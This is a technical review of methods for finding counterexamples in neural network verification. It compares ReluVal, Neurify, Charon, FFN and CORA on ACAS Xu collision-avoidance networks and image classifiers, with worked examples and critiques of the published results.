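The paper's summary of these results does not match its table. According to the text, ReluVal found 50% more counterexamples on average, but even when the attack used 50 starts, ReluVal found 40 to the attack's 24, or 67% more. With 10 starts, ReluVal found more than six times as many. The paper also reports an average miss rate of 61.2%, but the correct average is 61%, because finding 17 of 40 means missing 57.5%, not the printed 58.5%.

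A larger problem is that the attack was still improving when the experiment stopped. The last column of the table shows the expected results if every start had the same chance of success on every property, about 1.6%, which was chosen to match the result for 10 starts. The actual results follow this pattern closely. If the pattern continued, 200 starts would find about 38 of the 40. Some properties are probably harder than others, so the true number would be lower, but 50 starts is too few to tell.

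The paper gives no time limit for the attack, and ReluVal may have had far more computing time. ReluVal took 117,243 seconds to check property 2 on 34 networks, an average of 57 minutes each. Even if each start of the attack took a second, the attack could have made about 3,400 starts in 57 minutes. ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but Reluplex took only 5% longer on this property.

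Property 2 probably accounts for most of the 40 cases, since Marzari and colleagues count 34 networks that violate it. In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, the ReluVal researchers Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) checked the 15 properties again with ReluVal's successor, Neurify. They report 37 violated combinations of network and property, and none left undecided. Adding the three special properties that they used to map violations with ReluVal would bring the total to 40.

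At least one of those violations is easy to find by random sampling. On the network numbered 2_7, Marzari and colleagues prove that at least 2.35% of the input region violates property 2. Random sampling would therefore need at most 43 tests on average to find a violation. Checking 50 random starting points, without following any gradient, would find one about 70% of the time, which is better than the attack did across the 40 properties. The violating share of the input region may be much smaller for the other networks, but *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) also found violations in the ACAS Xu networks by sampling, without any proof.

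ReluVal's perfect score is also partly due to how the violated properties were identified. A property can be listed as violated only after some method has found a counterexample, and here that method was probably a verifier. The experiment therefore shows that the Carlini-Wagner attack, with up to 50 starts, misses many violations that a verifier can find, but not that a longer or better-suited search of the whole region would miss them too.

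### Maps of the violating inputs

ReluVal can also continue after it finds a counterexample. It keeps splitting boxes that contain violations, down to a chosen minimum size, and separates them from the boxes it can certify. This gives an engineer a fuller picture of which conditions to avoid than a single counterexample would.

Wang and colleagues made three such maps. Their property S1 requires one network to advise a strong right turn at every intruder distance from 400 to 10,000 feet, with the other four inputs fixed. ReluVal divided this range into 262,144 pieces, each about a centimetre wide. It certified 163,915 of them and found a violation in 98,229, with one listed as unresolved. The violations run from about 6,402 feet to the end of the range.

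Finding a violation here is easy, because the violating pieces make up 37% of the range and random testing would need fewer than three attempts on average. If we knew there was only one boundary between safe and violating inputs, repeated halving would locate it with the same precision in only 18 ordinary tests. ReluVal also proves that no violation lies below 6,402 feet, which tests cannot do. It proves less above the boundary, because it marks a piece as violating once it finds one violating input there, and the rest of the piece may be safe.

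The map for property S2 varies only the angle to the intruder, from −0.2 to 0 radians, and shows violations in two separate bands. One runs from −0.103 to 0, and the other, from −0.2 to −0.186, covers 7% of the range. Assuming a single boundary is therefore risky, and a search that stopped at the first violation could easily miss the smaller band.

All three maps vary a single input. Dividing all five inputs as finely as the distance in S1 would produce 2⁹⁰ boxes, far too many to process. A more direct method for a single input is ExactLine, introduced in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). It computes a network's exact output at every point along a line by finding where the network's linear pieces begin and end. On an ACAS Xu network, it revealed a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a "weak left" area that a plot of sampled points had missed. The paper suggests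 using it to check lines for counterexamples before starting a slower verifier.

### Tighter bounds and better cuts

Later researchers improved the bounds and the choice of cut. Most measured the effect on proofs, and the few results for violated properties are less impressive.

Neurify computes tighter bounds than ReluVal by replacing the formula of an undecided neuron with a sloped line instead of a constant, which preserves part of the dependence on the inputs. On the ACAS Xu properties, it was about 20 times as fast as ReluVal on average. The speedup was about 32-fold for properties 1 and 3, which hold on all the networks in the experiment. It was smaller for three properties that were violated, at 7-fold for property 2, which most of the networks violate, 16-fold for property 7, and 1.2-fold for property 8. Neurify also takes its test points from a linear solver instead of using midpoints,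 so these figures do not isolate the effect of the tighter bounds.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) still uses the simplest rule for splitting a region, which is to halve the input with the widest range at its midpoint. *Closing the Loop* notes that this rule takes little computation but doesn't account for how the network depends on each input. It also describes a common alternative that weights each input by the coefficients of the linear bounds. This adds little computation because the verifier has already calculated those coefficients.

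Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) criticise ReluVal's smear rule in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* because the gradient bound may be very loose, and even if the network reaches it, it may do so only in a tiny part of the box. Their own rule concentrates on the undecided neurons because these make the bounds loose. It calculates each neuron's range with a linear program, whose solution also includes shadow prices, the rates at which the optimum changes when a constraint moves. The constraints include the sides of the box, so the rule can use the shadow prices to estimate every neuron's new range after each possible cut. An undecided neuron with estimated range [l, u], where l is negative and u is positive, adds u · |l| to the cut's score. The rule chooses the cut with the lowest score, which is zero if the network becomes linear on the box.

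With three hours for each network, this rule found violations of property 2 on 32 of 34 networks, compared with 30 for the smear rule. On the 30 networks that both solved, it produced 31% fewer boxes and took 13% less time. On property 8, however, it produced 245 boxes instead of 95 and took about a fifth longer. The property 8 result comes from a single network, and when a search stops at the first violation, a different cut can change how soon it finds one.

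These results do not apply directly to ReluVal, because Rubies-Royo and colleagues do not test points in undecided boxes. Their procedure confirms a violation only when no neuron in a box is undecided, so that the bounds on the box are exact. A rule that settles neurons quickly suits this procedure. With midpoint tests, the search could have ended earlier under either rule.

In a more recent comparison using the verifier CORA, *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) points out that a steep gradient at the centre of a box does not guarantee that cutting in that direction will tighten the bound. Its rule instead calculates how strongly the size of the output bound depends on each input's width, and does the same for undecided neurons, which CORA can also split. On ACAS Xu, this rule reduced the average number of subproblems from 8,580 to 620. Proofs rose from 136 to 138, but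 counterexamples stayed at 47, with almost no room to increase because only one case remained unsolved. On a set of sentence classifiers with more unsolved cases, proofs rose from 297 to 311 and counterexamples from 647 to 652.

All of these rules cut a box parallel to its sides, which can suit the network poorly because the boundary where a neuron switches on or off usually runs at an angle to those sides. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020) proposed cutting along those boundaries and proved that, for a one-layer network, a finite number of such cuts makes the linear bounds exact.

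In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) extend the idea to deeper networks with a tool called DCut. They illustrate it with a network that computes the larger of two inputs, x and y, between 0 and 1, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x). The output never exceeds 1, but the second neuron switches between off and on along the diagonal y = x. However often a verifier halves the inputs, the box in the corner at (1, 1) still contains part of the diagonal, and the upper bound on the output there stays slightly above 1. One cut along the diagonal solves the problem, because the output is then x on the side where the neuron is off and y on the side where it is on.

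In a deeper network, a neuron's exact boundary is not a single straight cut, so DCut uses the neuron's lower and upper formulas. It creates up to three parts, one where the neuron is certainly on, one where it is certainly off, and one in between. It then rotates the coordinates so the cut is parallel to an axis again, and solves small linear programs to find the new input ranges. If a part remains undecided, DCut tests a midpoint, as ReluVal does.

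DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.5% of the ACAS Xu cases, sometimes by a wide margin. In one case involving property 3, it certified 64 pieces where ReluVal certified 33,000. Some of this advantage may come from DCut's bounds, which use Neurify's sloped lines. DCut's linear programs take time, though, and it was faster than ReluVal in only 11.6% of the cases. Hjort and Rezine focus on the pieces that the tools proved safe and give no separate results for violated properties, so it is unknown whether angled cuts lead to counterexamples sooner.

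## Charon: a gradient search in every subregion

The verifier Charon runs a new gradient search in every subregion, whereas ReluVal tests a midpoint. In *Optimization and Abstraction*, Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019) tested Charon on 585 problems with image classifiers. Charon found violations in 123 of them, Reluplex in one and ReluVal in none. The experiments do not show how many of the 123 needed more than the first search, which covers the whole input region.

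### The recursion

Charon checks robustness properties, which require a classifier to assign the same class K to every input in a region. The margin F(x) is the score of class K minus the highest score of any other class, so a point with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample. Charon handles a region in four steps.

1. Run projected gradient descent (PGD) inside the region, to find a point x* with as low a margin as possible.
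2. If the margin at x* is zero or less, return x* as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, choose a way of computing bounds and try to certify the region.
4. If that fails, cut the region in two and apply all four steps to the first part. If Charon certifies that part, move on to the second.

In step 3, Charon chooses between abstract domains, the kinds of shape used to enclose the values a layer can produce. Intervals enclose them in a box. Zonotopes are symmetric shapes with slanted sides, so they can represent two neurons rising and falling together. Charon can also keep several shapes separate instead of merging them into one, which gives tighter bounds but takes longer.

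### How a failed search guides the proof

Charon uses x* even when it satisfies the property, whereas ReluVal discards a midpoint that reveals no violation. A low margin at x* suggests that only tight bounds will certify the region, and the position of x* helps Charon decide where to split it.

A learned policy makes both choices from four numbers: the distance from the region's centre to x*, the margin at x*, the size of the gradient there, and the average side length of the region. The policy multiplies them by a matrix of about 20 weights to get five outputs. Two outputs set the type of shape and the number of shapes to keep. Another two determine whether to cut the longest side or the input that most influences the score of class K, with influence measured as in ReluVal. The last output sets the position of the cut, from 0 (through the centre) to 1 (through x*).

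Anderson and colleagues learned the weights from 12 properties of one ACAS Xu network. They scored each set of weights by the total time Charon needed to solve the 12 problems, counting any problem still unsolved after 700 seconds as 1,400 seconds. They minimised this total with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next weights to try. This method suits the task because each trial is slow and the total has no useful gradient, since a tiny change in the weights can switch the type of shape.

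They learned the policy on a network with five inputs, then applied it to image classifiers with hundreds or thousands. They suspect the policy carries over because it uses so few features. The cost function scores a fast proof and a fast counterexample the same way, so the policy is not specifically tuned to find violations.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, argue that a point satisfying the property, such as one returned by a failed search, cannot show why the proof failed. Their verifier, which splits on neurons, instead uses the point where the computed lower bound is lowest. Charon's x* is where the search found the real network closest to a violation, while their point is where the proof falls furthest short. That favours their point for proofs, but x* may be the better guide to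 a counterexample. They did not compare their method with Charon's.

### An example with nothing to find

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the recursion with a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The score is 1 − h₁ + 2h₂ for class 0 and h₁ − 2h₂ for class 1. The property requires class 1 whenever both inputs are between 0.3 and 0.7.

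The margin depends only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂. It equals 2s − 1 for s ≤ 1 and 3 − 2s for s > 1, so it peaks along the box's diagonal s = 1 and falls to its minimum of 0.2 at two opposite corners, (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7). Since the margin is always positive, the property holds and no search can find a counterexample.

| Region for x₁ and x₂ | True lowest margin | Shape used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
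| [0.3, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.7] | 0.2 | zonotope | cut at x₁ = 0.5 |
| [0.3, 0.5] and [0.3, 0.7] | 0.2 | zonotope | certified |
| [0.5, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.7] | 0.2 | zonotope | cut at x₂ = 0.42 |
| [0.5, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.42] | 0.6 | interval | certified |
| [0.5, 0.7] and [0.42, 0.7] | 0.2 | zonotope | certified |

The proof takes five searches and five bounds. If Charon computed the bounds first and searched only where they failed, it would need two searches. In general, a proof that ends with m certified regions takes 2m − 1 searches in Charon's order and m − 1 if the bounds come first. The difference matters because a search takes much more computation than a midpoint test. Ten steps of PGD require ten runs of the network and ten gradient computations, which is several times the computation needed for plain interval bounds.

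Charon searches first because its policy needs x*. In this example, the off-centre cut at x₂ = 0.42 is useful. Below it, h₁ is at least 0.8 and h₂ is at most 0.12, so intervals prove a margin of at least 2(0.8) − 4(0.12) − 1 = 0.12. If Charon had halved x₂ at 0.5, the same calculation would have given −0.2, and intervals would have failed to prove that the margin is positive. The cut at 0.42 helps even though, by Charon's rule, it would mean that the search had stopped at the corner (0.5, 0.3), where the margin is 0.6, and missed the lower margin at (0.7, 0.7).

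Tighter bounds would have saved more searches than a better cut. Over the full box, a sloped upper bound like Neurify's gives h₂ ≤ (s − 0.6)/2. The margin is then at least 2s − 2(s − 0.6) − 1 = 0.2, which certifies the whole box after a single search.

### Termination up to a tolerance

As described so far, Charon might never stop. If a region contains a violation, no valid bound can certify the region, and the gradient search might miss the violation however small the region becomes. Anderson and colleagues therefore change step 2 to accept any x* with a margin of at most δ, a small positive tolerance. They prove that Charon then always finishes with either a proof or such a point.

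The proof makes two assumptions about diameters, where the diameter of a set is the greatest distance between two of its points. First, each cut leaves two parts whose diameters are less than λ times the original, for some fixed λ below 1. Second, the shape that encloses the outputs has a diameter less than C times that of the region, for some constant C. If the full region has diameter D, the output shape after k cuts therefore has a diameter less than CλᵏD, which eventually falls below δ/2. Every score in the shape then differs from the corresponding score at x* by less than δ/2, so the margin between class K and any rival changes by less than δ. If the margin at x* is more than δ, class K keeps the highest score throughout the shape, and the bounds certify the region. If the margin is δ or less, Charon returns x*.

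This argument works for any point in the region, so it gives no reason to prefer gradient search. Testing midpoints with the same tolerance would give the same guarantee.

Charon may also return a point that almost violates the property but doesn't. With δ = 0.25, it could report the corner (0.3, 0.3) of the XOR example as a counterexample, although the property holds. Checking whether the point's margin is zero or less detects such points, but leaves the property undecided.

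The first assumption also requires more than keeping cuts away from the region's edge, which Anderson and colleagues describe as an easy way to satisfy it. Halving the short side of a long, thin box hardly changes its diameter, so the policy must also keep cutting the long sides. Even then, the theorem gives no practical time limit, because halving every side of a region with 784 free pixels once takes 784 levels of cuts.

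### What the experiments compared

The full experiment had 602 problems on seven networks, which classified either handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) or small colour photographs (CIFAR). Six of the networks were fully connected, with three to nine layers of 100 or 200 neurons, and one was convolutional. In each problem, every pixel above a brightness threshold could take any value up to full brightness, and the other pixels stayed fixed. Each tool had 1,000 seconds of processor time per problem.

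Charon solved 84.7% more problems than the version of AI² that uses a single zonotope and 59.7% more than the version that uses up to 64. AI² is an earlier verifier that attempts only proofs, so it cannot report the violations included in these totals. ReluVal and Reluplex could not handle the convolutional network, so the comparison with them used the other 585 problems. Charon solved every problem that ReluVal solved and 2.6 times as many overall. It solved 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

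ReluVal found no violations, which is surprising after its 40 out of 40 on ACAS Xu. Anderson and colleagues say it has no counterexample search, although it does test midpoints. The large number of inputs probably explains much of the result. After ten cuts, a subregion's midpoint differs from the centre of the full region in at most ten pixels, while a single gradient step can change every free pixel. The comparison is therefore good evidence that gradient search works better than midpoint testing on images.

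Anderson and colleagues set out to measure how counterexample search affects Charon, but they only compared Charon with other tools. They did not run a version that searches once and then only attempts proofs, or one that spends the same computing time on restarts over the full region. The first search may have found all 123 violations or only a few of them, so the comparison is not evidence for searching in every subregion.

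Anderson and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the policy either. On problems where the property holds, ReluVal solved 35% to 70% as many as Charon, but the two tools also compute different bounds. They could not run ReluVal's splitting strategy inside Charon because the library they used does not support ReluVal's symbolic intervals.

Henriksen and Lomuscio came closest to running the missing experiment a year later, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*. They tested VeriNet, a verifier that also runs a gradient search in every branch but splits on neurons instead of inputs. Each search starts from a point that a linear solver proposes as a possible violation. On three fully connected digit classifiers, VeriNet found violations in 453 of 1,350 cases, each in less than a second. It found all but one of them in the first round of searches,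 before any splitting.

This suggests that Charon's first search also found most of its counterexamples, but Charon and VeriNet start their searches from different points and split regions differently. VeriNet and Neurify both timed out on another 81 cases. Any violations in those cases would be hard to find, so repeated searches would matter most there, but VeriNet's repeated searches found none.

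### When a new search helps

Anderson and colleagues argue for searching again after a cut because gradient descent can stop at a local minimum and is more likely to succeed in a smaller region. A cut forces the next search to start somewhere else, and it can exclude a slope that leads away from the violation. Restarting over the full region also provides new starting points, without any bounds, so the case for searching in subregions depends on excluding such slopes and on discarding certified pieces.

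Splitting a region can also keep a search from reaching a counterexample. Suppose that only the corner (0.3, 0.3) of the XOR box broke the property. A search over the full box reaches that corner if it starts on the corner's side of the diagonal, which is half the box, so at least one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time. After the cut at x₁ = 0.5, a search in the left half also succeeds 75% of the time, because only a quarter of that half lies beyond the diagonal. A search in the right half always fails because it cannot cross the cut. One search in each half therefore has the same chance of success as two over the full box.

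Discarding certified pieces can save substantial computation. In the earlier one-input network, a gradient search over the whole interval needs ten random starts on average. Charon's recursion needs about 4.6 searches and 3.6 bounds if it uses plain interval bounds, splits each interval in half and takes the left half first. If it computed the bounds before searching, it would need about 3.2 searches and 4.6 bounds. Both versions take less computation than the ten random starts, because a plain interval bound takes much less computation than a search.

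The same recursion wastes much work if it takes the right half first. In 72% of runs, the first two searches fail and Charon moves on to the piece from 0.75 to 1, which contains no counterexamples. Charon runs 63 searches there while cutting the piece into parts small enough to certify.

When a network has many inputs, a new search can also nearly repeat the previous one. Halving the range of one pixel out of several hundred leaves nearly the same region, and a search of the half that contains the old x* will probably return to it. Mądry and colleagues got nearly equal losses from different random starts, which suggests that such repeats often add little on image classifiers.

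Later tools therefore limit their repeated searches. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* runs a 40-step PGD attack before it starts branch and bound. It also repeats a second attack with random step sizes and momentum, stopping early if success looks unlikely. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* searches a restricted box only after a ten-step attack fails. It then runs 128 ten-step searches in parallel on a GPU, starting from the box's lowest and highest corners and from random points inside it.

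## Sampling in a shrinking box without any proof

*Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das, Mohalik, Ray and Banerjee, 2021) introduced FFN, which searches smaller and smaller boxes, as ReluVal and Charon do, but never computes a bound. FFN found a counterexample in every ACAS Xu case that the verifier nnenum had shown to be unsafe, usually in far less time. This result is the most direct challenge to the idea that a search should discard only what it has proved safe. However, published figures for the share of inputs that violate each property suggest that FFN was fast because violations were common. On most of the networks, uniform random sampling would have needed fewer tests than FFN.

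### From a property to an objective

FFN chooses where to look next based on which of its failed tests came closest to a violation. To measure this, it tries to maximise or minimise one output that the property mentions. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score, so FFN maximises that score. Property 3 requires that it never gets the lowest score, so FFN minimises it.

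This objective is cruder than the margin, which for property 2 compares the score for "clear of conflict" with the highest other score. If the score for "clear of conflict" rises from 10 to 30 while the highest other score rises from 12 to 40, FFN's objective improves even though the gap to a violation grows from 2 to 10. FFN still checks the full property on every sample, so a poor objective can misdirect the search without producing a false counterexample.

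Property 7 requires that neither "strong left" nor "strong right" ever gets the lowest score. FFN minimises only the score for "strong right", so it finds a violation involving "strong left" only by chance. It found a counterexample to this property in at most 90 of 100 runs, perhaps partly because of this one-sided objective.

### How the box shrinks

The search is a version of RACOS (randomised coordinate shrinking). *Derivative-Free Optimization via Classification* (Yu, Qian and Hu, 2016) introduced RACOS for functions without usable gradients. RACOS divides the points tested so far into good and bad, then looks for a box that contains a good point and no bad ones. FFN does this in four steps.

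1. Draw 150 points uniformly from the current box and run the network on each. If one breaks the property, stop and report it.
2. Rank the points by the objective, together with the best point from earlier rounds. Label the top few good and the rest bad.
3. Pick one good point and one input at random. For each bad point, move the lower or upper limit of that input to a random value between the bad point and the good one, so that the bad point falls outside the box.
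4. Return to step 1 with the smaller box. Give up when every side is narrower than 10⁻⁶.

After a failed search, FFN starts again with a new random seed, until it reaches a limit of 60 seconds.

Das and colleagues illustrate the method with the toy steering network from ReluVal, whose output is x + 2y for x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. They require the output to stay below 15. The violations fill a small triangle at the corner (6, 5), which is 1/32 of the box, so random sampling needs 32 tests on average. Three samples give 8 at (4, 2), 13 at (5, 4) and 14 at (6, 4), so (6, 4) is the good point. FFN happens to pick x, and its random cuts shrink the range of x to the single value 6. Violations make up an eighth of what remains, so each test is now four times as likely to hit one. The next sample, (6, 5), gives 16, which violates the limit.

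The same procedure can also discard the violations. Suppose the three samples are (4.5, 4.5), (5, 1.5) and (5.5, 2), with outputs of 13.5, 8 and 9.5. The first is the good point. If FFN picks y, it raises the lower limit of y and keeps the whole triangle. If it picks x, it has to lower the upper limit below 5 to exclude (5, 1.5), which removes every violation, because they all have an x of at least 5. Every later box lies inside this one, so FFN can then find a violation only by restarting. A verifier cannot discard the same piece, because the output there ranges from 7 to 16 and no valid bound would certify it.

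FFN also discards far more at a time than a verifier usually can. To exclude nearly 150 bad points along one input, it has to fit the new range between the good point's nearest neighbours on either side, which on average leaves less than about 1.3% of the old range after one round. ReluVal would need six or seven halvings to shrink the range that much, and would have to certify every part it discarded.

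### What the original method does differently

RACOS has two safeguards that are missing from FFN's published pseudocode. It builds each new box from the full region instead of the previous box, so a bad cut need not be permanent. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, it also drew 5% of its samples from the full region, wherever the current box was. (In another respect RACOS is bolder. In those experiments it fixed all inputs but one at the good point's values, which reduced the box to a line.)

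Yu and colleagues' analysis shows what the second safeguard is worth. Let p be the violating share of the full region and q the average violating share of the shrunken boxes. If a fraction λ of the samples come from the boxes, a sample hits a violation with an average probability of

(1 − λ)p + λq.

This is greater than p only if q is greater than p, so shrinking helps only if violations are denser in the boxes than in the region as a whole. If the boxes miss every violation and λ is 0.95, the search needs 20 times as many samples as uniform sampling, but it still succeeds eventually. In FFN, λ is 1, so the search can never succeed once its boxes exclude every violation.

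Yu and colleagues prove that methods of this kind can find a nearly optimal point in polynomial time under two main conditions. First, the objective must worsen away from the best point by an amount that stays between two power functions of the distance. Second, the mistakes in separating good areas from bad ones must not be too concentrated around the best points. The second condition fails in the toy run that discarded the triangle. Yu and colleagues also note that such methods do not always beat uniform random search.

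Shrinking the box slows the search on the earlier one-input network if the bump is made 1,000 times narrower. FFN's first 150 samples include a point on the bump only 1.5% of the time. Otherwise all the samples tie at zero, so FFN shrinks the box around an arbitrary one and wastes three or four more rounds there. It would need roughly 40,000 to 50,000 samples on average, compared with 25,000 for uniform sampling and at most 15 for the left-first search that discards only certified pieces.

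### The test on ACAS Xu

Das and colleagues ran FFN 100 times on each case, using an ordinary laptop processor. They compared its times with those of Neurify and nnenum, the verifier from *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020). Given enough time, nnenum computes a network's exact range of outputs by following the set of possible values through the layers and splitting it wherever a neuron could be on or off.

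FFN and nnenum found the same violations. Property 2 fails on 43 of the 45 networks, and properties 3 and 4 fail on three networks each. The comparison tested properties 5 to 10 on only one network each, and two of these six cases were violations. The paper gives times only for cases where FFN succeeded in more than 90% of its runs. There are 43 such cases, 36 of them for property 2. FFN was faster than nnenum in 40 of the 43 and faster than Neurify in 41. The table shows a selection of these cases, with average sample counts for FFN and times in seconds.

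| Property | Network | Samples | FFN | nnenum | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1_7 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2_7 | 36 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2_4 | 170 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2_9 | 2,012 | 0.5 | 50 | 6 |
| 2 | 4_9 | 2,650 | 0.6 | 27 | 55 |
| 2 | 1_4 | 10,959 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| 2 | 3_2 | 18,921 | 5 | 13 | timeout |
| 8 | 2_9 | 22,643 | 5 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1_2 | 35,872 | 8 | 1 | 17 |
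| 2 | 1_6 | 69,740 | 19 | 29 | 33 |

The largest speedups on easy cases are weak evidence that FFN searches well. On network 1_7, the first random sample typically violates property 3, so nearly the whole input region must consist of counterexamples. FFN is 100 times faster than nnenum there because nnenum does other work before it reports a violation. The times for networks 2_9 and 4_9 are better evidence, because both verifiers needed at least 6 seconds while FFN needed about half a second.

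Because FFN cannot prove a property, Das and colleagues suggest running it first and passing the unsolved cases to a verifier. The verifier NeuralSAT has since used this kind of search as its first attack.

### What the sample counts reveal

For property 2, FFN needed fewer than 150 samples on average on 19 of the 36 networks. Most of those runs ended in the first round, before FFN had cut anything, so on these networks it was mostly sampling uniformly at random. It needed 170 to 185 samples on another five networks, 253 to 318 on three, 874 to 3,075 on five, and more than 10,000 on the other four.

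If about a hundred random tests are enough to find a counterexample, roughly 1% of the region violates the property, and splitting the region helps very little. Certifying half of it would save about 50 tests. FFN ran about 4,000 tests a second, so those 50 would take little more than a hundredth of a second, and the verifier would have to compute its bounds faster than that to save any time.

One divided by a network's sample count is only a rough estimate of its violating share, because after the first round FFN draws its samples from boxes that depend on earlier results. Boetius and colleagues list exact violating shares for three of the networks. Another tool had taken between four and a half and twelve and a half hours to compute each one.

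| Network | Violating share for property 2 | Average tests, uniform sampling | Average tests, FFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5_8 | 2.20% | 45 | 48 |
| 4_3 | 1.43% | 70 | 122 |
| 4_9 | 0.15% | 667 | 2,650 |

On network 4_9, shrinking the box made the search slower. FFN took 2,650 samples on average to find a violation. Under uniform sampling, that count would imply a violating share of 0.04%, about a quarter of the true value. Boetius and colleagues' method proves that the share is at least 0.08%, so uniform sampling needs at most 1,250 samples on average, less than half of what FFN used. FFN's first round finds a violation only 20% of the time. For the average to reach 2,650, the other runs must have taken about 3,150 more samples each, whereas uniform sampling would have needed 667.

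The same seems true of most of the others. Marzari and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the violating share for each of 34 networks, with at least 99% confidence. On 25 of the 32 networks that can be compared, FFN used more samples on average than uniform sampling would need even if the violating share were at that lower limit. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, but on network 3_7 FFN used 3,075 samples when uniform sampling would have needed at most about 714.

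### The hard networks

Splitting has more to offer on networks where violations are rare. Four of these are 1_2, 1_4, 1_6 and 3_2, where FFN needed between about 11,000 and 70,000 samples. Seven more networks violate property 2 but are missing from the table of times because FFN succeeded in 90% of its runs or fewer. They are 5_3 and the six remaining networks whose numbers begin with 1. All nine networks for one of the five previous advisories are therefore hard for FFN. (The two networks on which property 2 holds are 3_3 and 4_2. Marzari and colleagues report that the verifier α,β-CROWN proved this in 74 and 85 seconds.)

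On network 1_6, FFN found a violation in 96 of its 100 runs, after 19 seconds on average. This is close to what independent restarts would produce. If every second has the same chance of success and the average wait is 19 seconds, about 4% of runs will not have found a violation after 60 seconds. By the same reasoning, a success rate of 90% or less means an average wait of at least 26 seconds, or about 100,000 samples. FFN would probably need at least that many samples on the seven missing networks.

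Even these numbers do not rule out random sampling. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so 70,000 tests take roughly 900 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second by processing the samples in large batches. FFN's 19 seconds on network 1_6 are therefore partly due to a slow implementation.

The verifiers had mixed results on the four hard networks with published times. nnenum was eight times faster than FFN on 1_2, equally fast on 1_4, and slower on 1_6 and 3_2. Neurify was slower than FFN on the first three and timed out on 3_2. This experiment does not show whether testing midpoints in uncertified boxes would find these violations sooner, because nnenum splits on neurons and Das and colleagues did not run ReluVal.

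### More than five inputs

Das and colleagues left image classifiers for future work. The documentation for *ZOOpt* (2018), a toolbox that includes RACOS, warns that extra inputs badly damage the performance of searches without gradients. When Yu and colleagues tested RACOS on two standard functions with up to 1,000 inputs, adding inputs hurt its performance less than that of three rival methods. In both functions, however, the best value for each input is 0.2 whatever the others are, which suits a method that cuts the range of one input at a time. In a network that mixes its inputs, the best range for one input can depend on all the others, so a cut that looks right at one good point may remove violations elsewhere.

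Later work on RACOS has mostly tried to make it converge faster. In *Scalable Acceleration for Classification-Based Derivative-Free Optimization*, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) add another random shrinking step to SRACOS, the successor to RACOS, and prove that this can speed up the search. The extra step still discards parts of the region without proving them safe.

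## CORA: test points computed from the bounds

FFN chooses its next samples from the results of earlier ones, without computing bounds. The verifier CORA computes a bound on every subregion and also uses it to calculate which input to test and to trim away inputs that cannot violate the property. On a set of sentence classifiers, Koller and colleagues found 647 violations with these test points in 50 rounds of the search, compared with 257 for a gradient attack. The attack takes only one step, however, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. The evidence for trimming is stronger, and trimming helped CORA much more with finding violations than with proofs.

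### Inputs and outputs share their factors

CORA encloses inputs and outputs in zonotopes, the symmetric shapes with slanted sides that Charon also uses. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + ⋯ + β_q g_q, with every β between −1 and 1.

Here c is the centre, the vectors g are the generators, and the numbers β are the factors. A box is a zonotope with one generator for each input, whose length is half the width of that input's range. The factors fill a q-dimensional cube, and the zonotope is a projection of that cube.

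To pass a zonotope through a linear layer, CORA multiplies the centre and the generators by the weights and adds the offsets to the centre, leaving the factors the same. A ReLU that is on throughout the region changes nothing, and one that is off throughout sets its coordinate to zero. For an undecided neuron with range [l, u], CORA approximates the ReLU by a line through the origin with slope u/(u − l), which is the slope of the line through the ReLU's values at l and u. The approximation is too low by at most −lu/(u − l), and CORA adds this error as a new generator with its own factor.

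The output zonotope therefore has the input's own factors, followed by factors that stand for approximation errors. Any point in the output zonotope comes with values for all the factors, and the values of the input factors identify one input. CORA picks the output point deepest in the unsafe set, finds the corresponding input, and runs the real network on it.

Koller and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, each between −0.707 and 0.707 (that is, 1/√2), so that x = (0.707β₁, 0.707β₂). A linear layer rotates the input by 45 degrees and adds 1 to the first coordinate:

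h₁ = 1 + β₁/2 − β₂/2
h₂ = β₁/2 + β₂/2

The first neuron ranges over [0, 2], so its ReLU has no effect. The second ranges over [−1, 1], so CORA replaces its ReLU with h₂/2 plus an error between 0 and 1/2. The outputs are

y₁ = 1 + β₁/2 − β₂/2
y₂ = 1/4 + β₁/4 + β₂/4 + β₃/4,

where β₃ is the error factor.

Suppose an output is unsafe when y₁ is at least 3/2. The highest y₁ in the zonotope is 2, at β₁ = 1 and β₂ = −1, which corresponds to the input (0.707, −0.707). The network's actual output there is (2, 0), so the first test finds a counterexample. Testing the midpoint of the box instead would have given (1, 0), which is safe.

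### A sign error in the published formula

In general, the paper describes the unsafe set by inequalities of the form Ay ≤ b. For one row a of A, the lowest value of a·y in the output zonotope is a·c minus the sum of |a·g| over all generators g. If that exceeds the corresponding entry of b, the region is safe. The zonotope reaches this lowest value when each factor is −sign(a·g), so that is the point to test.

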